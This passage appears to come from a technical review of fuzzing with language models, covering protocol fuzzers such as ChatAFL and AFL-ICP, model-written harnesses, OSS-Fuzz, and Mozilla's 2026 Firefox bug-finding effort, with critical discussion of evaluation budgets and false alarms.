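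The main trial used six servers covering five text-based protocols and ran each fuzzer ten times for 24 hours. On average, ChatAFL made 47.6% more state transitions than AFLNet, reached 29.6% more states and covered 5.8% more code branches. It matched AFLNet's code coverage in about a sixth of the time. The grammars alone increased code coverage by 3.0%, adding the enriched seeds brought the gain to 3.9%, and adding the model's help when coverage stalled brought it to 5.8%. The grammars made almost no difference on Live555 and Kamailio, an internet telephony server, because both accept messages with missing or incorrect fields.

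ChatAFL also found nine previously unknown vulnerabilities. AFLNet found three of them in the same time, and NSFuzz, a classical fuzzer that tracks the server's internal variables, found four. One bug that both missed occurs when the server receives the requests SETUP, PLAY, PAUSE, PLAY in that order. Live555 freed memory while handling PAUSE, then used it when the second PLAY arrived. AFLNet had little chance of finding this bug because its seeds contained no PAUSE.

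Seven of the nine vulnerabilities were in Live555, so the total depends heavily on one server with poor seeds. Adding a recording of someone pausing a video to those seeds would have removed part of ChatAFL's advantage.

### More states but little more code

On Live555, ChatAFL made 91% more state transitions than AFLNet but covered only 2.4% more branches. The extra transitions can still be useful. The second PLAY in the sequence above runs much of the same code as the first, but the crash depends on it arriving after a PAUSE. That difference shows up in transition coverage but barely in code coverage.

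However, these fuzzers count states crudely. RTSP has four states, yet the fuzzers in the trial together reached 15 in Live555. Meng, Mirchev and colleagues had no true list of each server's states, so they counted every distinct response code as a state. Most of the 15 must therefore be different kinds of reply, including refusals, rather than different conditions of the server. The method can also miss states, because a server may send the same code, 200, after different requests.

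Other definitions of a state give very different counts. Wang, Xiang and colleagues report that for LightFTP, a small file server, AFLNet inferred 24 states and 184 transitions, while their own fuzzer, which tracks the variables that hold the server's state, inferred 4 states and 8 transitions. State counts are comparable only between fuzzers that use the same definition, as AFLNet and ChatAFL do.

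The same researchers reran ChatAFL and AFLNet on eight text-based servers, five times each for 24 hours. ChatAFL again triggered more state transitions on every server, by about 35% on average, but the two fuzzers reached roughly the same number of states. ChatAFL covered 2.1% fewer branches on average, with results ranging from 11.6% more to 24.2% fewer on Kamailio, where the original trial had found a 7% gain. Each fuzzer found five distinct crashes in Live555. The server versions differed between the two trials, and the second team was promoting a rival fuzzer, although it had no obvious reason to favour AFLNet over ChatAFL. ChatAFL's advantage in transitions looks solid, but its small advantage in code coverage looks doubtful.

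### Protocols that the model knows less well

ChatAFL never gives the model the protocol's specification. It relies on what the model learned about the protocol in training, and Meng, Mirchev and colleagues warn that it may do worse on proprietary protocols that the training data didn't cover.

*AFL-ICP* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatAFL on protocols that control industrial equipment, for example in the energy and transport sectors. The specification of one, EtherNet/IP, is 1,444 pages long. Such specifications are often PDF files with essential rules in tables and diagrams.

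The fuzzer AFL-ICP processes the protocol's specification before the campaign. Software converts the pages to text, and a vision model describes the diagrams. Gemini 2.5 Pro then selects the relevant chapters and extracts the message layouts, the state machine and the rules that link one field to another. It checks the result against the selected text and corrects errors. Next it writes seeds, including whole conversations that follow a path through the state machine. A coding agent writes the code that AFLNet needs to separate messages and identify states. AFL-ICP makes no model calls during fuzzing.

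The experiment covered seven programs, with five 24-hour runs for each fuzzer. All three fuzzers used the code the coding agent had written, so differences in coverage should come from the fuzzing method. Industrial protocols generally have no response codes like RTSP's, so the researchers used the function code, which identifies the operation in a message, as the state. The table gives the average number of states reached.

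| Program | Protocol | AFLNet | ChatAFL | AFL-ICP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| libmodbus | Modbus TCP | 20.6 | 22.6 | 23.6 |
| libplctag | Modbus TCP | 39.0 | 42.4 | 46.2 |
| OpENer | EtherNet/IP | 54.2 | 33.8 | 65.4 |
| EIPScanner | EtherNet/IP | 9.0 | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| FreyrSCADA | IEC 104 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 14.8 |
| IEC104 | IEC 104 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| libslmp2 | SLMP | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

ChatAFL did slightly better than AFLNet on Modbus, about the same on four other programs, and much worse on OpENer, where it covered as much code but reached 38% fewer states. Meng, Feng and colleagues attribute this to messages that triggered only shallow error handling.

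AFL-ICP reached 46% more states than AFLNet on average and 53% more than ChatAFL. Much of the gain came from FreyrSCADA, a closed-source program, so the fuzzers got no code coverage from it and depended more on good seeds. Without FreyrSCADA, the average gain over AFLNet is 21%. As in the ChatAFL trial, code coverage rose less than state coverage, with AFL-ICP covering 12.7% more lines than AFLNet.

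The researchers blame ChatAFL's poor result on OpenER on the model's lack of detailed knowledge about industrial protocols. The message format may also have contributed, because ChatAFL's developers designed it for protocols with readable text messages. Industrial protocols use binary messages, in which a byte's meaning depends on its position. When Wang, Xiang and colleagues asked a model to divide binary messages into fields, it correctly identified 93% of the fields in messages from DNS, which translates domain names into internet addresses. It identified only 24% in messages from SSH, the standard remote login protocol, even though SSH is common and its specification is public.

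Another AFL-ICP experiment isolated the effect of documentation by keeping the protocols the same and changing only what the model was given to read. When the model wrote seeds from the protocol's name alone, the results were erratic. On libslmp2, coverage fell far below AFLNet's because the model invented messages that the program immediately rejected. Plain text extracted from the PDF also gave uneven results. Only the fully processed specification helped consistently.

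Giving a model the specification adds little when it already knows the protocol. *MultiFuzz* (Maklad, Wael and colleagues, 2025) extended ChatAFL with agents that look up passages of the RTSP specification before they answer. Over three runs on Live555, the average number of state transitions rose by 2.3% and branch coverage by 0.9%. One of the three ChatAFL runs covered more branches than any MultiFuzz run. Three runs on one server can't establish a difference that small, but the contrast with the industrial protocols is large. Much of what a model contributes to protocol fuzzing seems to come from what people have written about the protocol. If the model hasn't learned that in training, the tester has to supply it in a usable form.

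### Judging the replies

A model needs less understanding to propose a useful message than to judge whether the reply is correct. Mistakes in judging are also more serious, because they raise false alarms or hide bugs, while a bad message wastes only a fraction of a second.

*RFCLLM* (Chen, Goldwasser and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) tested eight models on 1,482 questions about the state machines of 16 protocols. The models had to predict the next state, the conditions for a transition, the possible previous states, or every path from one state to another. The average score was lowest on RTSP, at 0.25 out of 1, although GPT-3.5 had done well on that protocol in ChatAFL's case study. ChatAFL needs only one request that changes the state, and several would work, whereas the questions in *RFCLLM* have exact answers that may include a long list of paths. Answers were also limited to 1,000 tokens, or several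 hundred words, which may have lowered the scores.

The models did much better with a correct table of transitions than with the text of the specification, so the main difficulty was extracting the rules from the prose. The text is sometimes ambiguous. For example, the specification of SCTP, a protocol for carrying data between computers, requires an endpoint to answer an unexpected request using the "same parameters" as in its original message. A reasonable reader can take this to mean the wrong one of two security tags, and a server built on that reading would let an attacker inject forged packets. An oracle that misread the text in the same way would pass the vulnerable server and report the correct one as faulty.

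AFL-ICP nevertheless uses a model as an oracle. The fuzzer records a selection of exchanges during the campaign, and afterwards Gemini 2.5 Pro compares the replies with the specification and must cite the clause that each suspicious reply breaks. The researchers then replayed each case and checked the clause themselves. They found 16 logic errors this way, which together with eight memory errors make up the 24 vulnerabilities they report.

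One of the logic errors was in the program IEC104, which accepted data messages from a client that had never sent the command to start data transfer. This error in handling the order of messages did not cause a crash. Another program waited indefinitely for the rest of an incomplete message header, so an attacker could tie it up by opening many connections and sending only part of a header on each.

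Some of the 16 reported vulnerabilities are not clearly vulnerabilities. One entry describes a program that lacks some standard functions. Four others are in EIPScanner, a client library for which the researchers had to write the server program themselves, so that program may have caused some of the wrong replies. The researchers also don't say how many of the model's bug reports failed their manual checks, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

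*SemFuzz* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports enough to calculate a false-alarm rate. SemFuzz has a model turn each rule in a specification into a test that breaks the rule, and state whether a correct server should respond normally or with an error. For example, TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, requires a certain field to come last in the client's opening message. When SemFuzz moved the field forward, the Windows implementation completed the connection anyway. Across seven implementations, SemFuzz flagged 16 suspected vulnerabilities, of which ten were real, while the best rival found five. Six of SemFuzz's 16 alarms were therefore false, even though it had to distinguish only two kinds of response.

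### A chess program

A fuzzer that can read the source code doesn't have to infer the state from replies. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *When Fuzzing Becomes Agentic*, using a small chess program from a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The user types moves for both sides as pairs of coordinates, and the program rejects illegal ones. A bug lets a white knight land one row beyond the edge of the board and overwrite the address of the routine that displays the board. Triggering the bug takes several legal moves to clear a path for the knight and bring it to the right square, then the command to display the board.

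The researchers' fuzzer, ASA-Fuzz, uses agents running on GPT-5.1-Codex to prepare the campaign. The agents read the source code, chose the position of the chess pieces as the main measure of state, and added code that prints it as 64 characters. They also wrote seeds and mutators, one of which finds a knight and gives it a legal move. The campaign then ran without further model calls, and ASA-Fuzz saved any input that led to a new state.

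In two hours ASA-Fuzz reached more than 100,000 different positions, 929 times as many as AFL++. Its saved games had a median of about 25 effective moves, compared with 7 for Fuzz4All, 3 for AFL++ and 2 for SGFuzz, a classical fuzzer that tracks state variables. AFL++ rarely got past the opening moves, but it had slightly higher code coverage, with about 470 jumps between blocks of code compared with 450 for ASA-Fuzz, so a ranking by coverage alone would have put it first.

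This is clear evidence that a fuzzer can cover most of the code it is ever likely to reach while exploring very little of the program's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that ASA-Fuzz is good at finding bugs. The headline number measures positions, which ASA-Fuzz was searching for, while AFL++ received no information about the board. Many of the 100,000 positions must also be equivalent for finding the bug, since moving an irrelevant pawn creates a new position. Yin and colleagues report positions, depth and code coverage but don't say whether any of the fuzzers triggered the bug.

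Chess is also an unusually favourable case. Any language model is familiar with the rules, and a single array in the program holds almost the entire state. A server's state may be spread over variables, files and open connections, and for a group of AI agents it isn't obvious what would correspond to the board. The experiment also lacks a comparison with a short hand-written program that plays random legal moves. Such a program might reach many positions too, so without it we can't tell how much of the gain came from the agents' analysis and how much from knowing the rules.

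When a search stalls, ASA-Fuzz can have an agent diagnose the cause and add seeds, write new mutators or redefine the state. The chess experiment didn't use this procedure, so the part of the design meant for harder targets remains untested.

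## Bugs found in libraries and browsers in daily use

Developers of libraries and browsers record the security bugs they fix. Over months, these records show what a fuzzing method finds in software that very many people use, which one-day experiments can't show.

### Whole programs for deep-learning libraries

PyTorch and TensorFlow, two popular libraries for building neural networks, work on tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. Many of their functions accept only tensors of certain shapes, and Python doesn't check the shapes until the program runs. Earlier fuzzers therefore tested one function at a time, or combined only functions whose rules somebody had written by hand.

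TitanFuzz, introduced in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Fuzzers* (Deng, Xia and colleagues, 2022), gets the rules from language models, which learned them from the hundreds of thousands of public projects that use these libraries. Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, writes the first programs. TitanFuzz then cuts a piece out of a program, and InCoder, a model that can fill gaps in code, writes a replacement. TitanFuzz favours programs that call many different functions and pass results from one to the next. Its oracle is differential testing, which runs each program on an ordinary processor and on a graphics processor and compares the results.

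One of its PyTorch bugs appeared only when a program called two functions in sequence. The program took logarithms of negative numbers, which gave NaN ("not a number"), and passed the results to a matrix function. The output correctly contained NaN on the CPU but not on the GPU. The bug disappeared if the program passed NaN values directly to the matrix function. The cause was a synchronisation fault between the two calls, so a fuzzer that tests each function separately can't find such a bug.

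TitanFuzz covered 51% more of PyTorch's code and 30% more of TensorFlow's than the best earlier fuzzers. It found 65 bugs, and developers had confirmed 41 of them as previously unknown.

However, models trained on ordinary code tend to write ordinary code, and the libraries' users have already run a lot of it. *Large Language Models are Edge-Case Fuzzers* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced FuzzGPT, which instead learns from programs that have exposed bugs before, collected from the libraries' bug reports and fixes. In one version, the model sees a few of these programs as examples before it writes its own. In another, it completes part of an old program. In a third, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the whole collection. FuzzGPT covered 61% more of PyTorch and 36% more of TensorFlow than TitanFuzz did, and it found 76 bugs. Developers confirmed 49 as new, and 11 of those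 were security vulnerabilities or had high priority. Mut4All and FeatureFuzz later used old bug reports in a similar way to test compilers.

### How a model writes a harness

For C and Java libraries, a model can write the harness and leave the inputs to a classical fuzzer. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. The model reads the library's documentation and source code and drafts a harness.
2. A compiler tries to build it.
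3. If the build fails, the model repairs the code from the error message and the compiler tries again.
4. The fuzzer runs the harness for a short time.
5. The model reads the coverage results to see which parts of the library the harness didn't reach.
6. The model refines the harness to reach them, or stops if the remaining gaps aren't worth the effort.

A fuzzing harness can compile and run but still make part of a library unreachable. *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zlib, a widely used compression library. A model-written harness set up a compression stream and called deflate, the main compression function. It compiled, ran and reached deflate, so a simple check would have passed it. But it never attached the optional header that a gzip file can carry, so no input could reach the code that handles headers. FuzzAgent shows its model the exact branch that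 the runs missed and the uncalled function that controls it, and the model then writes a harness that makes the calls in the right order.

In *Coverage-Guided Multi-Agent Harness Generation for Java Library Fuzzing*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) divided the loop among five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model. One agent researches the target, one drafts the harness, one repairs build errors, one reads the coverage and decides whether to continue, and one refines the harness. They chose seven methods (Java's term for functions) from six popular libraries. All seven already had a harness in OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software.

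The new harnesses covered a median of 26% more code than the existing ones, counting only code that runs during the call to the chosen method, which is the measure the agents were trying to raise. Across the whole package, the median gain was 6%. Each harness took about ten minutes and $3.20 to write.

The gain was clearest for ANTLR, a tool that generates parsers. Its existing harness builds a grammar from the fuzzer's text, then a parser from the grammar. The grammar step always failed, so the harness never reached the method that builds the parser. The agents wrote a separate harness for that method, with inputs that produce a valid grammar.

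In a 12-hour campaign, the new harnesses caused 14 crashes from three new bugs. Two were in a library that reads command-line options. The third was in the HTML parser jsoup, which a malformed page of about a kilobyte could crash. The sample of seven methods is small, but the existing harnesses already covered the methods that contained the bugs.

FuzzAgent works on a larger scale, and its agents also build the library, collect seeds, write the harnesses and examine the crashes. With earlier model-based tools, Lyu and colleagues had to spend 5 to 12 hours of manual work on each new library. They ran FuzzAgent on 20 C and C++ libraries in five separate 24-hour rounds. It covered 45% more branches than the OSS-Fuzz harnesses, and model calls cost an average of $3.17 per library. Switching off the coverage analysis reduced FuzzAgent's coverage by 18.5%. Using a newer model, GLM-5.2, with no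 other change raised coverage by 18%.

Lyu and colleagues also measured how much luck affects such results. When a tool wrote new harnesses for each trial, coverage typically varied by 10% to 13% of its average, compared with 1% to 5% when they reused the harnesses and repeated only the fuzzing. An experiment that fuzzes one set of harnesses many times therefore misses most of the randomness. PromeFuzz's developers had reported 22% more coverage than PromptFuzz, another harness-writing tool, from a single set of harnesses. In the repeated trials, PromeFuzz covered 5% less. Three of the FuzzAgent researchers had also developed PromptFuzz, so they weren't neutral, but the measured variation is large enough to make the original ranking doubtful.

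### Crashes that the harness causes

A crash caused by a faulty harness can look like a bug in the library. Lyu and colleagues trace one such case in libaom, which encodes and decodes AV1 video. A harness written by PromeFuzz let the fuzzer choose between two picture formats but always reserved memory for the smaller one. When the fuzzer chose the larger format, the encoder read past the end of the memory. Because the crash occurred several calls deep inside libaom, PromeFuzz's model attributed it to the library. The documentation the model had retrieved was correct but didn't include the rule on picture layouts that the harness had broken.

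The table shows how often this happened. The candidates are the distinct crashes that each tool's automatic checks had accepted as library bugs. Lyu and colleagues then examined them by hand.

| Tool | Candidates | Real bugs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFuzz | 89 | 5 | 94.4% |
| PromeFuzz | 316 | 1 | 99.7% |
| ProteusFuzz | 439 | 4 | 99.1% |
| FuzzAgent | 128 | 102 | 20.3% |

FuzzAgent does better because its agents look at the values in memory at the moment of the crash and then search for the rule that applies to them. Internal checks caught 20 of its 26 false alarms, and GLM-5.2 later classified 14 of those 20 correctly, so better models should reduce this kind of error. The researchers withdrew the other six after hearing from the libraries' maintainers. In one case libvpx, another video library, had run out of memory on an enormous picture. The video format allows pictures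 of 65,536 by 65,536 pixels, so the maintainers regarded the memory use as expected, though no documentation available to the agent stated this.

Maintainers have acknowledged or fixed 90 of the 102 bugs. Seven of the 21 bugs in libaom can be reached through the library's own command-line tools, so they can't be errors introduced by a test harness. The researchers also combined two libaom bugs into an exploit that lets an attacker run code on a machine that encodes video with one particular feature switched on.

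### Google's fuzzing service

OSS-Fuzz has run fuzzers continuously on open-source projects since 2016, using harnesses the projects supply, and reports the crashes. In August 2023 its developers began using a language model to draft harnesses and fix build errors, and they later had it run the harnesses and sort the crashes as well. By November 2024, according to Google, this had added coverage of more than 370,000 lines across 272 C and C++ projects. In one project coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434.

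The new harnesses exposed 26 vulnerabilities. One was in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and had probably been there for two decades. Google judged that the existing human-written harnesses couldn't have found it. Another was in cJSON, in a function that already had a human-written harness, which shows that a second harness can find bugs in code the first one already reaches.

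The 26 vulnerabilities are few next to the more than 11,000 that OSS-Fuzz had helped maintainers fix over eight years, but the 11,000 include everything that was easy to find when the service started. The model had worked on harnesses for little more than a year, and it found its bugs in projects that had already been through hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing.

By 2026 the service had reported more than 50,000 bugs of all kinds, according to Lyu and colleagues. The main constraint is now repair, because a maintainer still has to fix each bug. In July 2026 Google added CodeMender, an agent that looks for the cause of a crash and proposes a patch. The service tests every patch to check that it stops the crash and breaks nothing else, and Google's engineers also review it during the trial period (Kilian and Ingram, *From Finding to Fixing*, 2026). The patches cover only memory errors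 in C and C++ programs, and projects that forbid AI-written code don't receive them.

### Firefox in April 2026

The largest public record of bugs found with a language model comes from Firefox. In 2025 its developer, Mozilla, typically fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month. The number rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, and to 423 in April. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* breaks the April total down by source. Most of the bugs came from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was then available only to selected partners. The figures in the last three rows of the table are approximate because Mozilla describes them as rough thirds of 111 bugs.

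| How the bug came to light | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other language models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | about 37 |

Language models in Mozilla's own pipeline therefore account for about 345 of the 423 bugs, roughly four in five. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning that ordinary use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. It bases that rating on the type of crash, without building an attack to confirm it. Most of these bugs wouldn't be enough to take over the browser on their own, because Firefox runs web page content in a sandbox, a process with restricted access to the rest of the computer.

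Mozilla starts many copies of the model on separate virtual machines and gives each one a particular file. It in effect tells each copy that the file contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a test that triggers it. The model reads the code, forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong, then writes and runs a test, rather than generating inputs in bulk. If nothing happens, it can revise the hypothesis and try again. Mozilla built this on its existing fuzzing infrastructure. Further steps remove duplicates, pass each bug to a developer and track the repair.

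The oracle is AddressSanitizer, which fuzzers also use. It adds checks to a program when it is compiled and stops the program as soon as it touches memory that it shouldn't. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used the same approach on other software in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They report that Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that an earlier model had found this way, and all of them were real.

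Mozilla had earlier asked GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read risky code and report suspected vulnerabilities, but they produced too many false positives for this to be practical on a large scale. A model that only reads code can't check its suspicions, so a wrong report can look as convincing as a correct one. When the model also has to produce a test that makes Firefox fail, most wrong suspicions never reach a developer. Mozilla credits the improvement both to this change and to more capable models. Mozilla's record doesn't show how much each contributed, although the new pipeline was already finding many bugs with Claude Opus 4.6, a weaker model than Mythos Preview.

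### Why reading finds bugs that fuzzers miss

One of the Firefox bugs involved the HTML attribute `rowspan`, which sets how many rows a table cell spans. Firefox limits the span to fit a 16-bit field, but the value 0 has a special meaning and bypasses the limit. A table with more than 65,535 rows then overflows the field. Fuzzers had missed this bug for years, although a very short test triggers it.

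Carlini and colleagues describe a similar bug in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have fuzzed heavily. When it decodes H.264 video, FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and records which slice each part of the picture belongs to. It uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". If a frame contains 65,536 slices, far more than the handful in ordinary video, one of them has that number. The decoder then treats an area outside the picture as part of that slice and writes beyond its memory. The weakness dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when developers reorganised the code.

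A fuzzer would have to reach a very large count in a single input. Coverage probably gives it little help, because each additional row or slice mostly runs the same code again. The 14-character password posed the same problem. A model that reads the code can see that the field holds 16 bits and work out the count it needs.

Reading code also helps find bugs that involve several processes. To test whether an attacker could escape Firefox's sandbox, Mozilla lets the model alter the code of the sandboxed process, as though an attacker had already taken it over, and look for a way out. Mozilla has fuzzing techniques for this boundary but considers the model's coverage much more complete. The model's failed attempts were also informative. In Mozilla's logs, it repeatedly tried an escape route that outside researchers had used in earlier years, and failed because Mozilla had since changed the design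 to close it.

### False reports and the case for fuzzing

Google argues for continuing to fuzz on grounds of accuracy and cost. Kilian and Ingram write that agents that scan code often produce many false positives, which developers have to investigate. Even without that problem, they argue, most open-source projects can't afford to scan a large codebase continuously with a frontier model. OSS-Fuzz is free for these projects and has a false-positive rate close to zero.

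The complaint about false reports is well founded. In October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the programme that pays researchers for finding flaws in its open-source software. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes the company as blaming a surge of automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Anyone can have a model write a plausible report in moments, but a maintainer needs much longer to show that it is wrong.

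This argument applies to models that report bugs without running a test. It is much weaker against a pipeline like Mozilla's, which uses the same kind of crash oracle as a fuzzer. Fuzzing doesn't guarantee accuracy either, and 315 of PromeFuzz's 316 candidates were harness errors. OSS-Fuzz gets its low false-positive rate from harnesses carefully written by people or well-checked models.

The argument about cost is stronger. Carlini and colleagues spent just under $20,000 on about a thousand runs against the operating system OpenBSD. The most serious finding, among several dozen, was a 27-year-old bug that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000. A company can easily afford this, but a volunteer project can't do it for every new version.

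Accurate reports also burden maintainers when there are many of them. More than 100 people contributed code to the Firefox fixes. When Carlini and colleagues published in April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the team had found, partly because human experts checked each report before the team sent it.

### Bugs that don't cause a crash

AddressSanitizer detects memory errors, so a fuzzer or model that relies on it will miss logic bugs. A program with a logic bug runs smoothly but breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave, for example by showing one user another user's files. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find these bugs, and the simplest ones worked best. AFL-ICP and SemFuzz looked for logic bugs in network protocols.

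A formal proof goes further than either method because it covers every input within its scope, while a test covers only one. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. A computer can check every step of such a proof. Until recently, these proofs took experts years to write, and the one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. One of the new proofs, for a RISC-V processor library, shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

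No amount of fuzzing could establish that guarantee, but the guarantee does not cover longer inputs, programs with several threads, or wrong answers that involve no memory error. The test programs also work much like a fuzzing harness, so code that they never call presumably remains unproved. Fuzzing is still useful for software without a proof and for properties that nobody has written down precisely enough to prove.

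### How far a bug record can be trusted

The Firefox figures can't show that models are better than fuzzers at finding bugs. Mozilla didn't reserve part of the browser for fuzzing alone as a comparison, and it doesn't report how much money or computer time went into each method. Mozilla had also fuzzed Firefox for years before using the model and had fixed what the fuzzers found, so the bugs that remained in April were ones that fuzzing had missed. Any sufficiently different method would have had an advantage, and a new fuzzer run on code that only a model had examined might have produced a similar jump.

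The totals also depend on how developers count. Mozilla used to group the memory bugs it found internally under a few CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities. In Firefox 150, three of these numbers covered 316 bugs. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, report that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each bug, so those three entries would now be 316. They warn that CVE counts alone don't reliably measure security, since companies don't have to assign numbers to bugs they find themselves. Mozilla was still using frontier models to find and fix security bugs in November 2026, months after the April effort.

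*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) makes a closer comparison between two systems that Google routinely runs on V8, the part of its Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Fuzzilli is a classical fuzzer designed for JavaScript engines, and BigSleep is an agent that reviews each day's code changes and writes tests for the bugs it suspects. Both look for bugs in new code, so neither is just finding bugs that the other missed over many years.

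From April to September 2026, BigSleep filed 441 reports and Fuzzilli filed 316. Fuzzilli had more reports labelled as vulnerabilities, 178 to BigSleep's 95, but many of them were duplicates, because one bug can crash in slightly different places and look like several. Groß therefore counted only vulnerabilities that weren't marked as duplicates or intended behaviour and that had led to at least one repair. On that count, BigSleep found 45 and Fuzzilli 37.

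Only 25% of the specific bugs found by BigSleep and Google's fuzzing overlapped. Groß notes that this comparison tends to understate the overlap, which was about 60% in separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023. Even at 60%, each system finds a substantial number of bugs the other would miss, and Groß recommends that software companies use both. The comparison leaves out the cost of finding each bug because Google has put some effort into making its fuzzing efficient but hasn't yet done the same for BigSleep.

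## Comparisons at equal budget and by independent teams

The team that builds a fuzzer usually also chooses the competing tools, seeds and budget for its evaluation, and in most experiments on language-model fuzzers the team's own tool performed best. Two studies from 2025 were exceptions. In one, independent researchers repeated a published method and compared it with Csmith. In the other, researchers connected language models to AFL++ and found that the models seldom helped.

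### Two results against the models

Davide Italiano and Chris Cummins published a method for finding programs that a compiler makes larger than necessary. A language model starts with a trivial program and changes it in small steps, each following an instruction drawn from a list, such as adding a loop or some code that never runs. The tester then compiles the program under several settings, including one that aims for the smallest output. If another setting produces a smaller file, the tester has found a code-size regression. Italiano and Cummins used the method to find confirmed bugs in GCC, Clang and Intel's compiler.

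Ricardo, Santos Junior and colleagues (2025), in *On the Practicality of LLM-Based Compiler Fuzzing*, repeated the method and gave every fuzzer three hours on GCC 14.2. Csmith produced 2,063 programs, all of which compiled, and 96 showed a regression. The best of six language models produced 186 programs, of which 56% compiled, and found five regressions. The share of compiled programs that showed a regression was almost the same, at 4.65% for Csmith and 4.85% for the model.

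The best model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the largest of the six had 16 billion, so the experiment doesn't show how a large model would have performed. The hardware was also unequal, in the models' favour, because they ran on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, while the compiling ran on a laptop processor. Five regressions in about 100 compiled programs are too few to estimate the model's rate precisely, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 11%.

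A regression is only a sign of a bug. Ricardo and colleagues didn't report any to GCC's developers, and they note that many could share one cause or reflect a deliberate choice of speed over size. Csmith's success also doesn't extend to classical fuzzers in general, because YARPGen generated slightly more programs and found just one regression. The oracle matters too, since Csmith found no bugs in the six-month campaign run by GrayC's developers.

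Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing*, tested models on a different task, changing existing inputs. AFL++ can run more than 3,000 inputs a second, far more than a model can write, so they ran the model as a separate service. AFL++ sends it inputs, continues making its own random changes, and uses the model's versions when they arrive. The model receives up to 2,000 bytes of each input as hexadecimal digits. It is instructed to work out the format, choose a promising place to change and keep the file plausible.

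The study tested four open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, on FuzzBench, Google's standard platform for comparing fuzzers. Each campaign lasted one or four hours, with three trials. No model consistently beat plain AFL++. With three worked examples in its prompt, Llama 3.3 covered more branches than AFL++ after four hours on only 3 of 26 test programs. On six selected programs, the best of the four models was ahead of AFL++ on four after one hour but on only two after four hours. About 35% of the queries to the models timed out.

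The reason for the poor results is less clear. On seven of the programs, Llama's coverage was identical to two decimal places after one hour and after four, whichever version of the prompt was used. On the database SQLite it was 26.91% every time, while plain AFL++ rose from 45.58% to 63.30%. A fuzzer that falls back on AFL++'s own mutations when the model returns nothing should keep finding new code, so these campaigns probably stalled for a technical reason, which Lu and colleagues don't discuss. The study is good evidence that this way of connecting a model to AFL++ doesn't help, but weaker evidence that the model's mutations were poor.

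### Time, tests or money

The verdict on Ricardo and colleagues' campaign depends on what the two fuzzers get in equal amounts.

| Equal budget | Regressions found by Csmith | Regressions found by Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours | 96 | 5 |
| 100 generated programs | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| 100 programs that compile | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| The cost of the model's three hours | about 1,050 | 5 |

Ricardo and colleagues gave no prices, so the last row is an illustration that assumes an hour on the A100 costs ten times as much as an hour on the laptop processor. The model needs both machines, so its three hours would cost as much as 33 hours of Csmith, which would find about 1,050 regressions in that time if it kept up its rate.

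Comparing fuzzers at equal time is practical because a tester has limited time before a release and wants to find as many bugs as possible, so a fuzzer's slowness should count against it. Ricardo and colleagues also treat throughput as a rough measure of energy use. *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (2025), which presents LegoFuzz, similarly criticizes Fuzz4All and WhiteFox because both need several exchanges with a model for each round of tests.

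In *OBsmith*, Jiang, Zhu and Khurshid (2026) argue for setting the budget as a number of tests instead of a time limit. Their fuzzer tests JavaScript obfuscators, which make code hard to read without changing what it does. They note that a model's response time varies widely between runs and prompts, and is even less predictable when the model reasons at length before answering. Results under a time limit therefore depend on the provider's servers as well as the quality of the tests, and a change of model or hardware could reverse the ranking. Comparisons based only on the number of tests are also easier to reproduce.

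Giving each tool the same number of programs is a sensible way to learn whether a model's tests are better one for one, but it removes a classical fuzzer's main strength, which is speed. Jiang and colleagues allowed each tool 3,000 programs, which MetaMut's fuzzer, at 11 programs a second, would use up in under five minutes. They report that five JavaScript fuzzers failed to detect the 11 bugs that OBsmith found, but their detailed results show that each of the five found at least one of those bugs and jsfunfuzz found three. All five were also built to test software that runs JavaScript, and obfuscators fail in other ways.

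The choice of budget matters even when both fuzzers use a language model. FunFuzz's lead over Fuzz4All on GCC's C++ compiler was more than twice as large at equal time as at equal numbers of programs.

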